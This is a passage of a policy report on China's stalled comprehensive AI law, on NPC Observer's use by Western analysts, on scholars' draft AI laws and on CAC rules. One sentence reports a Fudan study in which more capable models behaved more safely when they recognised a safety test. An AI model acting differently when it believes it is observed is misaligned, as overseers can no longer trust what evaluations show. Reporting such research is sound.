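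A second possible reason is fear of holding back the industry, though the evidence for this is mostly indirect. When delegates asked for a law on computer chips in 2024, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, replied that such a law would have to take account of industrial development, market competition and international effects. The same concerns apply to AI. In July 2026 an NDRC spokesperson, Jiang Yi, compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily (ITHome's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026)). The article's headline was about speeding up the AI Law, but the remarks it reported from Jiang were about innovation, monitoring risks and keeping AI under human direction. These remarks do not show that the NDRC wanted to delay the law.

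Officials may also think that the technology is too unsettled for a law. Regulators gave this reason in 2025, when delegates proposed a law on another new industry, the low-altitude economy. They said the sector was still moving from exploration to regulated development and that other countries had no mature experience to draw on. Xu's comment about a worldwide problem suggests a similar worry about AI. But AI was no more settled in 2023, when the State Council put a draft law in its plan. Unsettled technology can explain slow drafting, but it cannot easily explain why the named law disappeared in 2025 or why the State Council called for faster work a year later.

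In its 2026 plan, the State Council calls for both narrow rules and a comprehensive law, so the two are not strict alternatives. The law may eventually draw on the narrow rules, in which case it would mostly collect and organise what regulators already require.

### The position in December 2026

Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology, gave the most recent detailed statement at a press conference on 3 November. Wang said China would review its experience of governing AI and speed up "foundational, comprehensive" legislation, Caixin reported. Wang also promised faster legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, along with safety standards and ethical norms for the technology's whole life cycle, but gave no timetable.

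This was slightly stronger than the March statement by the justice minister, He Rong, who promised to speed up *research* on AI legislation during the year. It is less clear who now leads the drafting. The Ministry of Science and Technology was leading it in 2024, but the public statements in 2026 have come from the NDRC and the Ministry of Justice. The lead may have changed, or those two bodies may have had more occasion to speak.

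Three days after Wang's press conference, the NPCSC ratified an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization. The ratification did not bring a domestic AI statute any closer to a vote. Scholars have published model AI laws, including one from Zhejiang University in October, but these are not government drafts.

By December 2026, 39 months had passed since the five-year plan mentioned AI. The two data laws and the Cybersecurity Law amendment each reached the NPCSC within about 25 months of their listing in Category I. The current term ends in March 2028, and bills that go through three reviews have taken about 10 months on average from first review to adoption. An AI bill on an average schedule would therefore need its first review by about spring 2027 to pass in this term. If it missed that date, it could still continue into the next term. When the last term ended, 15 bills were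 pending, and the new five-year plan included 14 of them.

The next test is whether the NPCSC's plan for 2027 moves AI from the sentence about research to the list of laws that the NPCSC intends to make. The Council of Chairpersons approved the NPC Standing Committee's *全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划* (2026) in principle on 24 December 2025, modified it on 20 April and released it in May. If the Council keeps to that calendar, it will approve the 2027 plan in principle within weeks, but the public will probably first see the agenda in the March work report.

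## How Western analysts of Chinese AI policy use the site

Clear citations of NPC Observer are hard to find in Western writing on Chinese AI policy. The few visible ones concern related subjects, such as data protection. In these, analysts use the site to find a text or check a bill's progress, but do not rely on it for judgements about AI.

The clearest example is DigiChina's (2021) guide to the Personal Information Protection Law, first compiled just before the law took effect. It lists NPC Observer's page on the law under "Other resources", beside China Law Translate's English text, but no claim in the guide depends on the link. DigiChina's page helps readers understand what the law means, with translations of three drafts, one of them by scholars, and a series of analyses. NPC Observer's page gives the drafters' official reasons for changing the bill. It has four official reports, from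 the first explanation in October 2020 to the last suggested changes the day before the vote, with their page numbers in the legislature's gazette. DigiChina used the site more directly in 2020, when it translated the draft Data Security Law from NPC Observer's copy.

### The Trademark Law correction

Another documented use began when Wei responded to a published blog post, perhaps by contacting its writer. China IP Law Update's *China State Council's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026), by the lawyer Aaron Wininger, translated the plan that the State Council released on 11 May and remarked that the Trademark Law was not in it, although a draft had come out for comment in December 2025. Wei pointed out that the NPCSC's 2026 plan did include the law. Wininger added a note at the top of the post saying so and correcting a wrong link.

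Wininger's remark was true, but it could have led readers to think the government had dropped the bill. The State Council's plan lists drafts that the State Council still has to submit to the legislature. Bills already with the legislature belong in the NPCSC's plan. The law was probably missing from the State Council's plan because it was already with the legislature, which would be a sign of progress.

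The AI law's absence from the State Council's 2026 lists has no such explanation, because the law is not among the NPCSC's bills either.

Several trackers and papers have made mistakes about the AI law's status that NPC Observer's explainers could have prevented. Akin Gump's *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024), an entry in a law firm's tracker, said that the State Council would submit a draft that year, but the plan had listed the draft only for preparation. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024), an academic comparison of the EU, China and the United States, expected the law in 2024 or 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *National People's Congress announced motion for development of Artificial Intelligence Law* (2025) marks an AI law as "under deliberation" from 17 June 2025, apparently because of a delegate bill.

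Wei also reaches policy readers through other publishers, which a count of citations to the site would miss, though the two examples here are not about AI. Wei (2026) lists an essay for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, titled "New Development Planning Law to Codify Party Authority in Detail", among the coverage of the March session. In December 2025, *The Diplomat* ran a piece by Wei on the backlash against a law that seals the records of minor drug offences (Wei, 2026, in *NPC Observer Monthly*).

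### What the other English sources cover

A paper on China's AI policy by the Carnegie Endowment (2025), another Washington think tank, combines several sources. It cites China Law Translate for agency rules, CSET for a technical safety document and DigiChina for a forum on an AI meeting of the Politburo, the Party's top leadership. For a profile of a Chinese legal scholar, it cites Concordia AI, an organisation that works on AI safety in China. Analysts who read Chinese can also use the official texts directly. *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China*, by Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), cites the State Council's and the NPCSC's plans from government websites.

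Concordia AI overlaps with NPC Observer most in March, when both cover the NPC's annual session. In 2026, NPC Observer's collection of documents included the 15th Five-Year Plan, an economic and social plan separate from the five-year legislative plan. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) reviewed all 30 of the plan's mentions of AI. The plan calls for "exploring pathways towards AGI development", though the Chinese term can also mean general-purpose AI rather than artificial general intelligence. The only concrete risks it names are data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches. Concordia AI also read the NPCSC's work report and concluded that a comprehensive AI law did not look imminent.

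Concordia AI mostly covers topics outside NPC Observer's subject, such as diplomacy, technical standards and safety research. Its *AI Safety in China #21* (2025) describes a Fudan University study that found more capable models were more likely to behave more safely when they recognised a safety test. In July 2026 Concordia AI launched the second version of its platform for monitoring risks from advanced models, according to its *AI Safety in China* (2026).

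The same 2025 issue noted that the State Council's legislative plan no longer named a draft AI law, which looked like a step back. It also reported a different reading by Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing, who argued in two Chinese newspapers that such plans are not rigid blueprints and that a comprehensive law would follow the narrower rules. Zhang had led the drafting of a proposed AI law and had an interest in the project's survival. Still, the State Council's return to "comprehensive legislation" in 2026 fits this reading better than the idea that the government had given up.

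Subscription services are faster than NPC Observer and follow the regulators more closely. Trivium China, a policy research firm, published *Still no timeline for an AI Law* (2025) the day after the State Council's 2025 plan came out. MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research, road traffic revisions* (2026) summarised the NPCSC's work report on the day its chairman delivered it.

They sometimes report in more detail on the legislature's thinking about AI. MLex's *China signals tailored approach to AI law as new risks mount* (2026) reported on a journal article by Wang Hongyu, a division chief in the research office of the Legislative Affairs Commission. A division chief cannot commit the NPCSC to anything, but Wang works for the body that would revise an AI bill. Full MLex and Trivium reports, unlike NPC Observer's, are for subscribers only.

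### Scholars' drafts of an AI law

With no official draft to read, English-speaking analysts have turned to drafts by Chinese scholars, which DigiChina and CSET provide in translation.

A team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institution, published the first version of its Model Law in August 2023 and version 2.0 in April 2024. Concordia AI organised a translation of the first version, and DigiChina hosts it. The Model Law centres on a "negative list" of AI products and services. Developing or offering anything on the list requires a permit, while everything else only has to be filed with the authorities. A permit applicant must be a legal entity established in China with a Chinese citizen in charge. A new National AI Office would run the system, normally deciding within 45 days of accepting an application.

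Several contributors to a DigiChina discussion noted that the draft's effect largely depends on what goes on the list, which it does not specify (Webster and Zhou, 2023, in *Forum*). One contributor, Mingli Shi, warned that a long or vague list could still hold the technology back. Shi also doubted that a new office would end the rivalry between regulators unless it had concrete powers. The privacy law had given the CAC a coordinating role, yet several agencies still shared supervision.

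The second major draft came in March 2024 from a group led by Zhang Linghan, and CSET published a translation that May. The draft puts stricter duties on "critical AI", such as systems that significantly affect infrastructure or individual rights. *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) would also let developers train models on copyrighted data without permission or payment, if the use differs from the data's original purpose, doesn't unreasonably harm the owner, and the developer conspicuously marks the source. People significantly affected by an AI system could demand an explanation and reject a decision made by AI alone.

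CSET introduces this text as "a preliminary draft of China's proposed AI Law", which makes it sound official. The translated subtitle, "Draft for Suggestions from Scholars", adds to the confusion, because the Chinese means a draft that scholars *propose*. NPC Observer's coverage of the official plans corrects this impression by showing that no such bill has reached the legislature.

Opinions differ on how much influence these drafts have. Wang and colleagues write that experts have substantially shaped Chinese lawmaking, and give the Personal Information Protection Law as their example. Graham Webster, introducing the DigiChina discussion, uses the same law to show that a scholars' draft may have little effect. Scholars drafted a privacy law for the government in 2005, but the project stalled for years, and little of their text is visible in the 2021 law. Both accounts cite DigiChina's interview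 with Zhou Hanhua, one of the scholars involved. The accounts are compatible if scholars mattered more as advisers in the later stages than as drafters of the first text. The fate of the 2005 text is the more useful precedent for anyone reading the AI drafts today. Those drafts are good evidence of which ideas are in circulation, but not of what a statute would contain.

### Rules that never reach the legislature

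The main limit of NPC Observer for work on AI is its subject. Laws stand at the top of China's legal hierarchy, above the State Council's regulations and the rules of individual agencies. But most of the binding rules written specifically for AI are agency rules, chiefly from the CAC. They need no vote in the NPCSC and no place in its plans. The most important, with the dates on which they became public, are:

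- **January 2022:** provisions on recommendation algorithms, which select what users see online.
- **December 2022:** provisions on "deep synthesis", which covers deepfakes and other synthetic media.
- **July 2023:** interim measures on generative AI services, which the CAC issued with six other authorities and which took effect on 15 August 2023.
- **March 2025:** measures on labelling AI-generated content.

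The first three rely on a registry. Before offering certain services in China, a provider must give the CAC detailed information about the algorithm or model. Wang and colleagues cite 2,579 entries by August 2024, including 1,919 deep synthesis algorithms.

Technical standards rank below the rules. In April 2025 the standards authority released three on the security of generative AI. The basic one lists 31 risks and describes how providers should test for them. The standards are formally voluntary, but Concordia AI explains that providers must submit material such as keyword lists and test datasets when they register, so in practice the standards work as requirements.

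An early preparatory document for the basic standard mentioned deception, self-replication and help with biological or chemical weapons, but the published drafts and the final version left these out. For someone studying how China handles extreme AI risks, that deletion probably matters more than any change of wording in a legislative plan, and anyone following only the legislature would have missed it.

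The legislature still matters because the agencies' rules build on its statutes, especially those on data and cybersecurity, and because it has been putting AI provisions into laws on other subjects. A 2023 draft law on academic degrees, for instance, raised the possibility of revoking a degree if the student had used AI to ghostwrite the thesis. Few AI specialists would think to read a bill on degrees, so the site's coverage of every national bill also helps them find such provisions.

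NPC Observer also covers the NPCSC's review of lower-level rules, which may be relevant to AI. Wei described a 2025 case in which citizens objected that Chongqing's rail regulations told operators to follow local standards for signs, although such standards are not binding. The Legislative Affairs Commission agreed that the text could be read as making them mandatory and recommended that the city interpret it consistently with national law. The case does not settle anything for AI, but a company could raise a similar objection to "voluntary" AI standards that regulators enforce through registration.

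### Reliability

NPC Observer depends on what the legislature publishes. When several reports from the March 2026 session were late, Wei noted that the NPC's own rules, as amended in 2021, require it to publish them "promptly", and argued that the longer the delay, the harder it was to defend as lawful. But Wei could not supply the missing reports, and the site likewise cannot supply the text of the science ministry's unpublished "framework draft" of an AI law.

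NPC Observer's coverage is also selective, as it was for the data and cybersecurity laws, so the lack of an article does not indicate how important a bill is.

NPC Observer's work is unusually easy to check because the site links to the Chinese originals, dates its corrections and keeps earlier versions of revised posts. It is also open about its uncertainty, as in its 2023 caution about the five-year plan's entry on AI.

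The site's reliance on one person is harder to offset. When Wei's fellowship was ending in 2026, the long analyses stopped first. That loss matters less to AI analysts than losing the basic coverage would, because the documented uses of the site are for texts and the status of bills. If the basic coverage also stopped, analysts could still find the Chinese documents on official websites, but they would have to piece together each bill's history themselves.
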